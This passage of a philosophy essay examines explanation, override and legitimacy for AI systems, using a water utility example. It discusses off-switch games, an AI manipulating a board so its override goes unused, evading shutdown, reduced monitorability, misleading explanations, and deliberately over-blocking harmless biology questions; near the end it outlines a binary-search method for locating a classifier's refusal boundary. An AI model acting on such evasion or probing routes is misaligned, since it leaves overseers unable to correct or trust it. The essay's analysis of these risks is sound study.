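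He also supports this step by comparing authorisation with consent. Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend while she is abroad. A neighbour who sees the friend driving off has reason to intervene unless the friend can show him proof that the owner agreed, such as the keys. Consent also counts for little if the woman does not know what she is agreeing to, and she must be able to withdraw it. Lazar thinks the same is true when a community authorises someone to govern. The residents who authorised the waterworks' system would need to know what powers they had given it and whether it still had them.

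For the fourth step, Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules a model applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the result, and who is responsible. They do not need a technical account of how the model works. An explanation of the whole decision system is often enough, so long as those in power could provide more if asked. Where secrecy is important, as in military operations, those in power can give the explanation to elected representatives in private.

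Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows how useful it can be to explain the rule a system applies. An automated system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, then sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay welfare benefits. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she rightly claimed benefits. People could see what was wrong with this rule without inspecting any code. Lazar says the government had no right to apply it.

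The water utility could meet much of this demand. It could publish what the system is authorised to do, which sensors it reads and which board authorised it, and engineers could test whether small changes in the readings reverse a block. But Lazar also wants evidence that a system decides for the right reasons, and he would like designers, where possible, to build models that show how much each factor contributed. An incomprehensible forecast would fall short of both.

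It would also make the city less self-governing. Lazar compares two people who make the same successful choices, one who understands why they are good and one who follows a horoscope and gets lucky. He thinks the second person is less self-determining, and that a community relying on processes it cannot understand is in a similar position. The comparison is a little unfair when the system has an excellent record, since trusting it is not like trusting luck. But even a city with good evidence that the system works would not know the reason for keeping chlorine.

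### Whether accuracy is enough

Many people would give up an explanation for a better decision. A patient offered one treatment that doctors understand and another that works better for unknown reasons would sensibly choose the second.

Lazar replies that this argument would justify too much. If good results made explanations unnecessary, they would also make legitimacy unnecessary whenever a ruler used power well. He argues that the patient's choice is reasonable because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. Many uses of AI in government meet none of these conditions. For example, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

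The waterworks falls between the two cases. People who comply with a block never see what would have happened without it, either. But engineers can at least test chloramine on disused pipes, while a judge has no similar way to test a decision about a defendant. The system's interests may also differ from the city's. Accuracy could therefore replace an explanation only to the extent that the utility had tested the system independently and limited its power.

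The patient can also refuse the mysterious treatment, so her choice does not show that anyone may impose it on her.

### An explanation owed to the person affected

Lazar thinks those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community. If a decision-maker without authority makes a correct decision, the person harmed by it may have no complaint, but the rest of the community does, in his view. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that each affected person has her own right to an explanation.

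The right protects what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. People need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and contest mistakes. These abilities matter most where people cannot realistically avoid an institution that has power over them. Vredenburgh gives the example of a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain its results.

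To influence or contest a decision, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, but to plan, they need to know what people in their position generally have to do to get the result they want. Evidence that something has gone wrong is usually not enough for someone to contest a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. An applicant without a lawyer in the family would probably not have known there was anything to complain about. Vredenburgh therefore thinks people should also have access, free of charge, to experts who can interpret explanations and speak for them.

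Vredenburgh also considers decision-makers, applying Scanlon's test that the right to explanation must not impose burdens anyone could reasonably reject. Highly detailed, personalised explanations would be too great a burden, so institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules. In the Robodebt case, publicising the general method was enough for people to correct mistakes, even though they did not know exactly how the system had produced their own notices.

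One part of this right could still be honored even if nobody can follow the forecast. The waterworks' system may be able to list changes that would lift the block, such as adding orthophosphate or replacing the lead pipes first. If it cannot, the engineers could submit ten versions of their plan and see which ones it allows. They would then know how to get permission but not why the conditions matter, so they could not contest the block by arguing that the system had given some factor too much weight.

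Vredenburgh would not always accept that compromise. Where a decision seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, the right rules out procedures that give them no chance to learn how to comply. A utility that punished engineers for breaking rules it could not state would clearly violate that right. Blocking one chemical without penalizing anyone is much less serious for the engineers, though residents who face lead or by-products have more at stake.

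Other philosophers doubt that people have a general right of this kind. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in "No right to an explanation" that it would often be unnecessary, impractical or badly targeted, according to a summary by the philosophy research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. Residents might well prefer regular lead tests to an explanation of a forecast. Some critics add that the right works best where institutions can state their criteria in advance. Where a decision-maker has to discover which factors matter, as the waterworks' system does, providing explanations that people can rely on and check may reduce accuracy.

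### Incomprehensible grounds

If the reasons are merely opaque, all these demands remain reasonable in principle, because a court could order disclosure or researchers could build better tools. Rost argues that only incomprehensibility defeats public reason, because citizens are supposed to judge whether all reasonable people could accept a justification, and they cannot judge one they cannot follow. In Rost's view, better institutions would not solve this, because theories of public reason have always assumed that rulers and citizens think in broadly similar ways. The theories would need new foundations to cover a ruler that does not think like its citizens.

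Citizens already accept many claims they cannot follow, such as a toxicologist's estimate of cancer risk, but other toxicologists can follow that estimate and have an incentive to expose mistakes. If no human can follow the system's forecast, nobody can check it for the public in this way. Danaher is uneasy even about relying on human experts to interpret algorithms, because people who do so exchange one authority they cannot question for another.

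Rost's claim therefore identifies a real difference, but its practical importance is uncertain. Rost concedes that if the reasoning is only opaque, the failure is a technical problem that researchers might solve. The engineers cannot tell whether it is, so it would be rash to give up on an explanation or to promise one. They can still separate the parts of a justification that depend on the forecast from those that do not.

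### The block, the rule and the system

Defenders of an incomprehensible system can say that people need a justification for the *system*, not for each decision. A decision actually raises three separate matters, and the water utility might give the engineers a reason for each:

- It blocked this change because the system forecasts a 17 per cent chance of serious harm.
- The rule is to block any change whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, counting serious harm as fifty times as large as the benefit of a switch.
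- The city relies on the system because its forecasts have been better than the engineers', an independent laboratory measured the results, and an elected board gave it a limited power that the board can withdraw.

Only the reason for this particular block depends on a forecast that the engineers cannot follow. If they have good evidence for relying on the system and no objection to the rule, they could not reasonably reject the block just because they do not understand the forecast. They could reject it if they had relevant information that the system lacked and no way to pass it on. A general justification for relying on the system cannot cover cases where someone has specific evidence that it is wrong.

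Their strongest objections are likely to be to the rule. It is easy to understand, and they need no skill in forecasting to ask why lead poisoning should count as fifty times the benefit of a switch, rather than five or five hundred. If the rule also counted the developer's legal costs, the engineers could reasonably reject that part, because a company's exposure to lawsuits is no reason for residents to keep drinking by-products. An engineer who merely thinks fifty is too high has a weaker objection. Residents bear the risks of both switching and not switching, so she cannot reject the figure just because it blocks her plan. The utility also cannot defend the figure by citing the system's accuracy.

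The reasons for relying on the system are facts that people can check, but the engineers could reasonably reject them if the checks were poor. They would have a strong objection if the system's good record came from its own logs or covered only minor harms.

A high average accuracy can also hide unfairness. Suppose the system gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, but 50 of the 1,000 concern an old district with few sensors, where it is right only half the time, compared with more than 97 per cent of the time elsewhere. Residents of the old district could reasonably reject a justification based on the 95 per cent average. Their complaint has weight under Scanlon's test, which requires considering each person's position rather than adding up everyone's benefits. The utility can answer them without anyone having to follow a forecast, by publishing results for each district and either adding sensors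 or limiting the system's power in the old one.

Danaher would still object that the engineers cannot examine the factors behind each decision, and Lazar would count that as a loss of self-government. Both are right that something is missing, since a system might reach good results by using information it should not have, and a record of results would not reveal this. But Lazar also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. A city that controls the rule, checks the results and hears objections retains far more legitimacy than one that receives only a message saying "blocked".

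This answer to Rost works only if people understand the harm. If the system blocked an action to prevent something for which humans have no concept, the utility could not state the rule in terms anyone could evaluate. People would then understand neither the rule nor the forecast, and Rost's conclusion would be much harder to avoid.

### Explanations that persuade without being true

An explanation can win people's acceptance without giving them understanding. Lazar points out that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt feel they understand American politics. An adequate explanation has to produce *justified* understanding, so making people feel informed is not enough to satisfy the publicity requirement.

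*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debating and fundraising are different from explaining a forecast to an engineer, who may be harder to convince about her own subject. Still, the results are a reason for caution about any explanation a system gives in its own defence.

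A more persuasive system can get the engineer to agree far more often, even when her agreement is almost no evidence that a block is justified. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of a system's blocks are justified, and that its explanations convince her in 90 per cent of justified cases and 30 per cent of unjustified ones. Being convinced then raises the probability that a block is justified from 50 to 75 per cent. If a more persuasive system convinces her in 95 per cent of justified cases and 90 per cent of unjustified ones, being convinced raises the probability only to about 51 per cent.

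The engineer might ask another AI to check the explanation. Vredenburgh suggests that the free experts could sometimes be AI systems, and Danaher considers giving everyone a personal assistant that interprets the algorithms affecting them. Danaher doubts this would help much, because most people would depend on someone else to build the assistant and would end up deferring to it. He cites the human-computer chess teams of the early 2010s, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. An assistant from an independent supplier could still find errors, but the engineer would then have to trust two systems.

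It is safer to ask for an explanation with a testable claim, such as that the pipes contain lead dioxide. If the system can offer no true explanation of this kind, the display should show that none is available, along with the forecast, the rule and the record. A fluent story about pipe chemistry would probably make the engineers more willing to comply, but it would leave them worse informed than admitting that there is no such explanation.

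### Reasons that did not produce the decision

Even a true and relevant reason may not be the one that caused the decision. The waterworks' system might cite lead, which is a real danger, when the developer's concern about complaints triggered the block. The engineers would then be arguing about the wrong thing, and if they removed the lead pipes, the system would give another reason for objecting.

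Lazar considers the objection that it is unfair to demand more of machines when people often invent explanations for their decisions afterwards. He replies that an institution can explain its procedures, evidence and authority without revealing anyone's private motives. This reply works for a court, where rules of evidence, opposing lawyers and appeals limit how much a judge's motives can affect the outcome. It works less well for an AI system that produces both the decision and the explanation, with no separate procedure in between.

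Methods for explaining a model can also mislead people. Vredenburgh describes techniques that build a simpler model to imitate a complicated one and then check whether the two give the same answers. The simpler model can be useful, but it may rely on different factors. Vredenburgh also raises the worry that decision-makers could use such a model to give people the illusion of understanding while hiding unfair treatment.

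In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced *monitorability* in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that people are less able to tell what the model is doing, and why, by observing it, including by reading its written reasoning. The model's stated reasons may still be true, but people are less likely to notice if they are false. If more capable models also prove harder to monitor, their explanations may become both more convincing and harder to verify.

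The engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by testing what the system does instead of asking it for its reasons. Lazar recommends testing for discrimination by changing one fact that should not matter, holding the relevant facts fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes. At the waterworks, engineers could give the system two plans that differ only in that one frees the developer from any legal liability. If the system blocks only the plan that leaves the developer liable, lead was not the whole reason. Such tests can miss a forbidden factor that the system infers from other information, as Lazar notes about race.

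The engineers could test the rule in the same way, using invented cases that state the probability of harm so that the system does not have to forecast it. If a change has a benefit of 1 unit and a possible loss of 20, a system that follows the published rule should block it when the probability of harm exceeds 5 per cent. The threshold should be 2 per cent for a loss of 50 units and about 1.1 per cent for a loss of 90. A system that blocks everything above half a per cent in all three cases is applying some other rule, even if it claims to follow the published one. Like tests of a system's track record, these tests are less reassuring if the system can recognise them.

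## Who may overrule the restriction

Tests like these may suggest that a block breaks the published rule, or the engineers may simply think the system is wrong. Either way, the utility has to decide in advance whether anyone can lift the block. An *override* is people's power to lift a restriction that an AI system has imposed. They can use it to correct the system's mistakes, but they can also mistakenly lift a restriction that was correct.

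### A kind master

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's view, the engineers would need some control over the system even if it never made a mistake. His *Republicanism* (1997) discusses slaves whose kind master never stops them from doing what they want. They are still unfree, because he could start tomorrow and nobody could prevent him. They have to flatter him and watch his moods. Pettit concludes that freedom is *non-domination*, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere at will.

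People can also face interference without domination. In another of Pettit's examples, a woman asks a friend to keep the key to the drinks cupboard and to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he refuses to return it tonight, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because she set the terms and can end the arrangement. Similarly, a law does not dominate citizens who share equal control over the lawmakers. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this view and argues that present-day AI already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power.

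In *Lecture I* (2024), on how algorithms govern people, Lazar mentions Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising material. Many users may have welcomed the change. Pettit would object that what billions of people read depended on one man's choice, which he could have reversed the next day.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) extends the argument to superintelligent AI. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. A pet with a kind owner may live well, but the owner still decides how it lives. A benevolent AI that people could not contest would dominate them in the same way, because they would have no control over whether it stayed benevolent.

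In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts power over others as domination only when it is illegitimate. His example of legitimate power is a basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions with the team's consent. Whether the system at the waterworks dominates the city therefore depends largely on whether the city can contest the system's decisions and take back the power it holds.

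Lazar defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, which is less demanding than Pettit's aim of eliminating the possibility altogether. Lazar adopts his definition for clarity and expects his argument to hold under most reasonable alternatives. A practical reason to prefer it is that people can rarely eliminate a possibility, even when they can reduce the risk. For example, a regulator strong enough to stop the waterworks' system from interfering at will might be able to interfere at will itself.

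The two standards differ most over a system that is almost certain to behave well. If the risk of wrongful interference were one in a billion, the system would hardly threaten the city's liberty in Lazar's sense, but it could still dominate the city in Pettit's. Lazar would also object to such a system, since he objects even to a benign dictator. In practice, nobody can show that the risk is that low, and a good override would reduce both the risk and the domination.

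### The cost of letting people decide

According to *Lecture I*, when an algorithm controls an interaction, people can refuse to comply only if its designers made refusal possible. The utility must therefore decide whether to build an override, and each option has a serious drawback.

If the engineers may lift any block they disagree with, they will lift the one on chloramine, because their plan looks sound and they cannot see the danger. The restriction then fails when they need it most, since they would already avoid anything they knew to be harmful. But if they may not lift it, the system has power over them even when it is wrong.

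Whether an override is worthwhile depends heavily on how well people can tell right blocks from wrong ones. In an invented example, a system blocks 1,000 acts, of which 900 would have done harm and 100 would not. People lift 80 per cent of the wrong blocks and 30 per cent of the right ones, which frees 80 harmless acts and 270 harmful ones. The override is then worthwhile only if blocking a harmless act does more than about 3.4 times (270/80) as much harm as allowing a harmful one.

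These people are fairly good judges, since they are nearly three times as likely to lift a wrong block as a right one. The override still does badly because right blocks are nine times as common as wrong ones, so most of the blocks they lift were right.

Requiring two engineers to agree would help if they judged independently. They would agree to lift 64 per cent of the wrong blocks and 9 per cent of the right ones, which would allow 64 harmless acts and 81 harmful ones. The threshold would fall from 3.4 to about 1.3. But engineers who trained together often have the same gaps in knowledge. In Washington in 2000, a second signatory would probably not have known about the lead dioxide either.

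Letting the engineers at the waterworks override blocks could do more harm than good, even though five out of six blocks are false alarms. Each harmful change they let through loses 49 units, after subtracting the benefit of the switch, while each harmless one gains only 1. To break even, they would have to be about ten times as likely to lift a block on a harmless change as on a harmful one.

Non-domination does not require that the engineers be able to lift each block themselves. A driver cannot overrule the police officer who stops her, but she can complain to a court, and she and her fellow citizens can change the traffic law. Similarly, the city could let the system decide individual cases while an elected board controlled the rule, heard appeals and kept the power to switch the system off. This makes the dilemma less severe because the board would not have to approve every forecast,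 though it would still have to recognise when the system as a whole was doing badly.

### When an AI system has an incentive to defer

An override is useful only if the system lets people use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. The human knows, and always chooses correctly.

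Under these assumptions, the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

Suppose the waterworks' system is considering a permanent ban on chloramine but does not know how residents weigh cancer risk against lead. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the ban would benefit them by 10 units and a 30 per cent chance that it would harm them by 20. Imposing the ban is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit on average. If the system asks the residents first and they always answer correctly, the ban goes ahead only if it benefits them, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units on average.

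The advantage of asking shrinks if the residents make mistakes. If they answer correctly with probability *q* whether the ban is good or bad, asking is worth 13*q* − 6, which is better than imposing the ban when *q* is above about 54 per cent. A confident system has little incentive to defer to fallible people. If it were 99 per cent sure that the ban was good, asking would be better only if the residents were right more than 98 per cent of the time.

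Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show her a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need for a balance in how uncertain a robot is about what people want, because one that is too uncertain keeps deferring and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

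In their game, the human's choice is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could find out another way, it might disable the switch, learn the answer and then decide for itself.

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two the code fits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the payoff from running the code in each.

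| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old type of code without asking, since a mistake there does little harm, and asks only about the new type, which could crash her computer. The best plan therefore gives her no say in half of the cases, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

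Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. In this model, a system that understood the residents' values as well as they did would have no incentive to leave them an override. A system that understood those values less well would have a reason to consult them about how to weigh the risks, even if they knew nothing about pipes. Between these extremes, even giving the human more information or the AI less sometimes makes the AI defer less often.

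People may also fail to use an override they have. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way if the robot grabs an item. The operator cannot see this. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30 per cent and would step in only above about 34 per cent. If she treats a request for oversight as routine, she will let the robot carry on, so the robot gains nothing by asking and goes ahead without doing so.

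If she knew that the robot asked only when it had found a hazard, its request would be enough to make her stop it. The waterworks' system could likewise warn the engineers instead of blocking them, if they had good reason to believe its warnings.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider orders in general in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a robot infers what a person wants from her orders, then either follows the latest order or does what it thinks will serve her better. Blind obedience is best only if she always gives the order that serves her best. If she makes mistakes, an ideal robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run its advantage over an obedient robot is greatest when she makes the most mistakes.

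This result depends on the robot having the right model of what she cares about. In simulations where ten features of an action mattered, robots that ignored some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

If the model in the engineer's household system includes her health and her water bill but omits her attachment to her father's well, the system will treat every order to restart the pump as a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey for an initial period while it checks whether its model can explain the person's orders. If the model often cannot explain them, it is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but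 that designers should favor obedience until the models improve.

A system that is uncertain what people want has an incentive to defer to them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a system that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Even if the goal is good for people, their power to revoke it makes the system less likely to achieve it. The system therefore gains by making them less likely to use that power, which it can do without hurting anyone. At the waterworks, it might become indispensable or persuade the board that overriding it is reckless, so that the board still has an override but never uses it.

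Clark also argues that a goal of protecting everyone's welfare does little to protect the few people who hold the veto. If the system manipulated a board of five in a city of half a million, the harm to those five would barely affect the city's total welfare. Clark acknowledges that it is disputed how many AI systems treat their goals as settled, and that a system may not act on an incentive, but the argument still shows why a benign goal is not enough to keep an override effective.

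### Pilots, drivers and the last word

Airbus has used flight computers to limit what pilots can do with the control stick since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose far enough to stall. The pilot cannot override these limits with the stick while the sensors and computers work, but the limits weaken or disappear when enough of that equipment fails.

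These limits can help even an expert. In January 2009, an A320 hit geese over New York and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Just before touchdown he pulled the stick all the way back. The computers kept the aircraft from stalling, but they also held the nose lower than he commanded.

The same protection can act on bad information. In November 2014, sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers wrongly detected a stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick back. They then overrode the protection by switching off part of the system that supplied its data, but they needed time and technical advice to work out how. European regulators later told other crews how to respond.

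Losing a restriction suddenly can be dangerous too. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot and stall protection shut off. The pilots had final control of the aircraft but did not understand what was happening. One of them kept pulling the nose up, which the computers would normally have limited. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

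On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots officially had final authority over MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. They could counter it with switches on the control column or cut power to the motor it used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, the software relied on a single sensor, and it could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

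In October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air flight counteracted MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down, more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, and landed safely. By March 2019, pilots knew about MCAS, and the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight also cut power to the motor. But they were flying too fast to adjust the tail by hand, so they turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

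Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and it did not return to service in the United States until late 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and cannot push the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

Drivers have much more freedom to overrule speed assistance, which the European Union has required in all new cars since July 2024. The car reads road signs or maps and warns drivers when they exceed the limit, or gently slows down. They can press harder on the accelerator or switch the function off until they next start the car, so it hardly restricts them. British trials of an earlier system showed the weakness of an override that anyone can use at will. Drivers went more slowly overall, but those most inclined to speed also overrode the system most.

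The accidents show that a right to overrule is of little use to people who do not know what the machine is doing or have no time to respond. They do not show that either humans or machines should always make the final decision. Engineers at a waterworks usually have days or weeks to respond, so an override is more practical there than in a cockpit. But the engineers may have nothing to compare the forecast with, whereas a pilot can often see that a machine is wrong by looking at the horizon or comparing instruments.

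### Checks on a far more capable system

Rost also thinks that the formal existence of an override is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. He assesses any proposal to let an AI system govern along six dimensions:

- Legitimacy: does the arrangement meet a defensible standard for political authority?
- Accountability: does the system have to disclose and justify its decisions, and can anyone impose sanctions?
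- Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down?
- Non-domination: can people effectively contest what it does?
- Subsidiarity: does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot handle?
- Resilience: can the rest of government carry on if it fails?

In existing institutions, one check can be weak while the others still work. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else when the term ends. With a radically superior AI, Rost expects legitimacy, accountability and non-domination to fail together, because all three require overseers who can judge the system's decisions for themselves.

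He expects trouble with the remaining dimensions for separate reasons. The system might be able to evade a shutdown, its success would tempt people to let it make more decisions, and a single failure could affect everything that depended on it.

Rost considers the objection that his framework decides the result in advance, because it takes standards from democratic and republican theory and applies them to a system defined as exceeding all humans. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while the sentencing program COMPAS partly fails the one for legitimacy. He adds that when a system fails a standard, this may reveal a limit of the theory rather than a fault in the system.

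This reply shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but it does not fully answer the objection. Under a radical asymmetry, overseers by definition can no longer evaluate the system, so checks that depend on evaluation must fail. It remains uncertain whether a given system has reached that point on a given question. The engineers might be unable to judge a forecast of how the pipes will behave in ten years, but they could easily find out whether lead levels rose last month.

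Some safeguards, such as a *delay*, need very little of this ability. The utility could let the engineers lift a block after 90 days' notice, during which they could test chloramine on disused pipes. A delay is less useful if the harm takes years to appear or if waiting is itself harmful. It also should not end automatically if the danger is irreversible, as with the engineered microbe.

*Appeal to a second system* could supply some of the judgment that people lack. In the earlier example of 1,000 blocks, suppose a second AI lifts 80 per cent of the wrong ones and only 5 per cent of the right ones. It allows 80 harmless acts and 45 harmful ones, so the appeal is worthwhile even if a harmful act does somewhat more damage than a wrong block. But if both systems learned from the same data, the second might repeat most of the first one's mistakes. If it lifted only 10 per cent of the wrong blocks,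 it would allow 10 harmless acts and 45 harmful ones, a worse ratio than people achieved on their own.

Rost thinks several systems checking each other could reduce the danger of a single failure. Bales mentions that AI systems that care about people might build institutions to limit what other systems can do to people. People would then depend on the goodwill of the protecting systems, and Pettit's objection would apply again unless people could choose and replace those systems.

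*Limited mandates* restrict the damage a system can do, as the ceiling in the delegation model did, but the limits tend to weaken. Rost describes how legislators may hand over more decisions because earlier ones went well, or approve afterwards what a system did without permission in a crisis. The boundaries between subjects are also vague, so a system in charge of corrosion could argue, perhaps correctly, that corrosion depends on water pressure, and pressure on the price of water.

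An independent court or regulator could rule on such boundaries. It would sometimes need expert help, but it would mostly interpret the mandate, which is easier than evaluating a forecast. The ruling would have to be binding. Rost describes a European Union procedure in which national parliaments can object that a proposed law oversteps the Union's role. If enough of them object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member governments did not support it.

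*Expiry dates* let people end a system's power by doing nothing. Rost compares them to the term limit of a Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans and lived among people who expected him to step down. Modern emergency powers have often stayed in force after the emergency ended.

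These safeguards all assume that the system stops when it is supposed to. Rost finds no proven way to guarantee this for a system clever enough to evade its limits. He allows that such a system might accept correction because keeping people's trust helped it govern well, but then people would again be relying on its judgment.

Even an obedient system can become impossible to remove. After ten years, the engineers might no longer know how to run the plant without it, and the board would then have to renew its mandate even if they were dissatisfied with its record. The utility could prevent this by having the engineers run the plant themselves for a few weeks each year, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The engineers would probably make some mistakes that the system would have prevented, so the utility should schedule the practice when demand is low and no change of treatment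 is under way.

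## Refusals by today's AI systems

Engineers practising to run the plant by hand would probably ask a chatbot for help, and it might refuse some of their requests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra does defensive work such as code review but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw. Suppose an engineer worries that a hacker could open the ammonia feed through the plant's control software. Astra will review the code and help her fix the flaws, but it will refuse to write a working attack, even if she wants one to show the board that a flaw is serious.

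She can still write the demonstration herself or hire someone who can, but she may have trouble finding out why the system refused. Her wording, her earlier messages or something about her account could have caused it.

### How a refusal arises

Developers train models to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, so two engineers could ask the same question and get different answers. OpenAI does not say whether it tells users that it has flagged their accounts.

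Developers also add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how they work in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When a classifier detects a request about a restricted part of biology, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user sees a notice of the switch and gets an answer, which may be weaker.

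Finally, developers decide who may use which version. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier, which removes the classifiers for approved security workers, and a Red tier, which gives them a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced attack techniques with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent in the Blue tier, while the Red tier's model completed 95.0 per cent. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference because the model's training was enough to make it refuse.

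Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which will look for flaws in software but will not write attacks that exploit them. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A refusal by Fable 5.1 therefore does not show that the model cannot help.

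Another safeguard in Astra stops a task when a monitor suspects that the model is exceeding its authority. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Programmers who use Astra through their own software don't have that option. OpenAI warns that its safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to security.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

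Anthropic knowingly blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5. Medical and malicious research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic therefore also blocked questions that were very probably harmless, as a safety margin. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 the company narrowed the margin and reported about 85 per cent fewer switches to a weaker model in its tests.

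*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response for the whole group. If the possible harm is severe enough, Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would cause it. The other 999,999 people then get a refusal although they meant no harm. They might resent it less if the notice explained that the decision was based on the request and not on them.

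### Grounds that a developer cannot disclose

An AI system cannot fully explain some refusals without revealing the information it is withholding. Suppose a model declines a question because the answer covers the step in growing a pathogen that amateurs usually get wrong. Explaining this would tell an attacker which step to work on. This is opacity through secrecy, which here protects the public as well as the company.

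An attacker can learn from a refusal notice even if it gives no reason. Suppose he writes 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from innocent to blatantly harmful, and the classifier blocks every version beyond a certain point. If the system tells him when it blocks a request, he can try the middle version, discard the half of the list that can't contain the boundary, and repeat. He finds the boundary in about ten attempts. If the system instead gives weaker answers without telling him, he has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slower and less certain.

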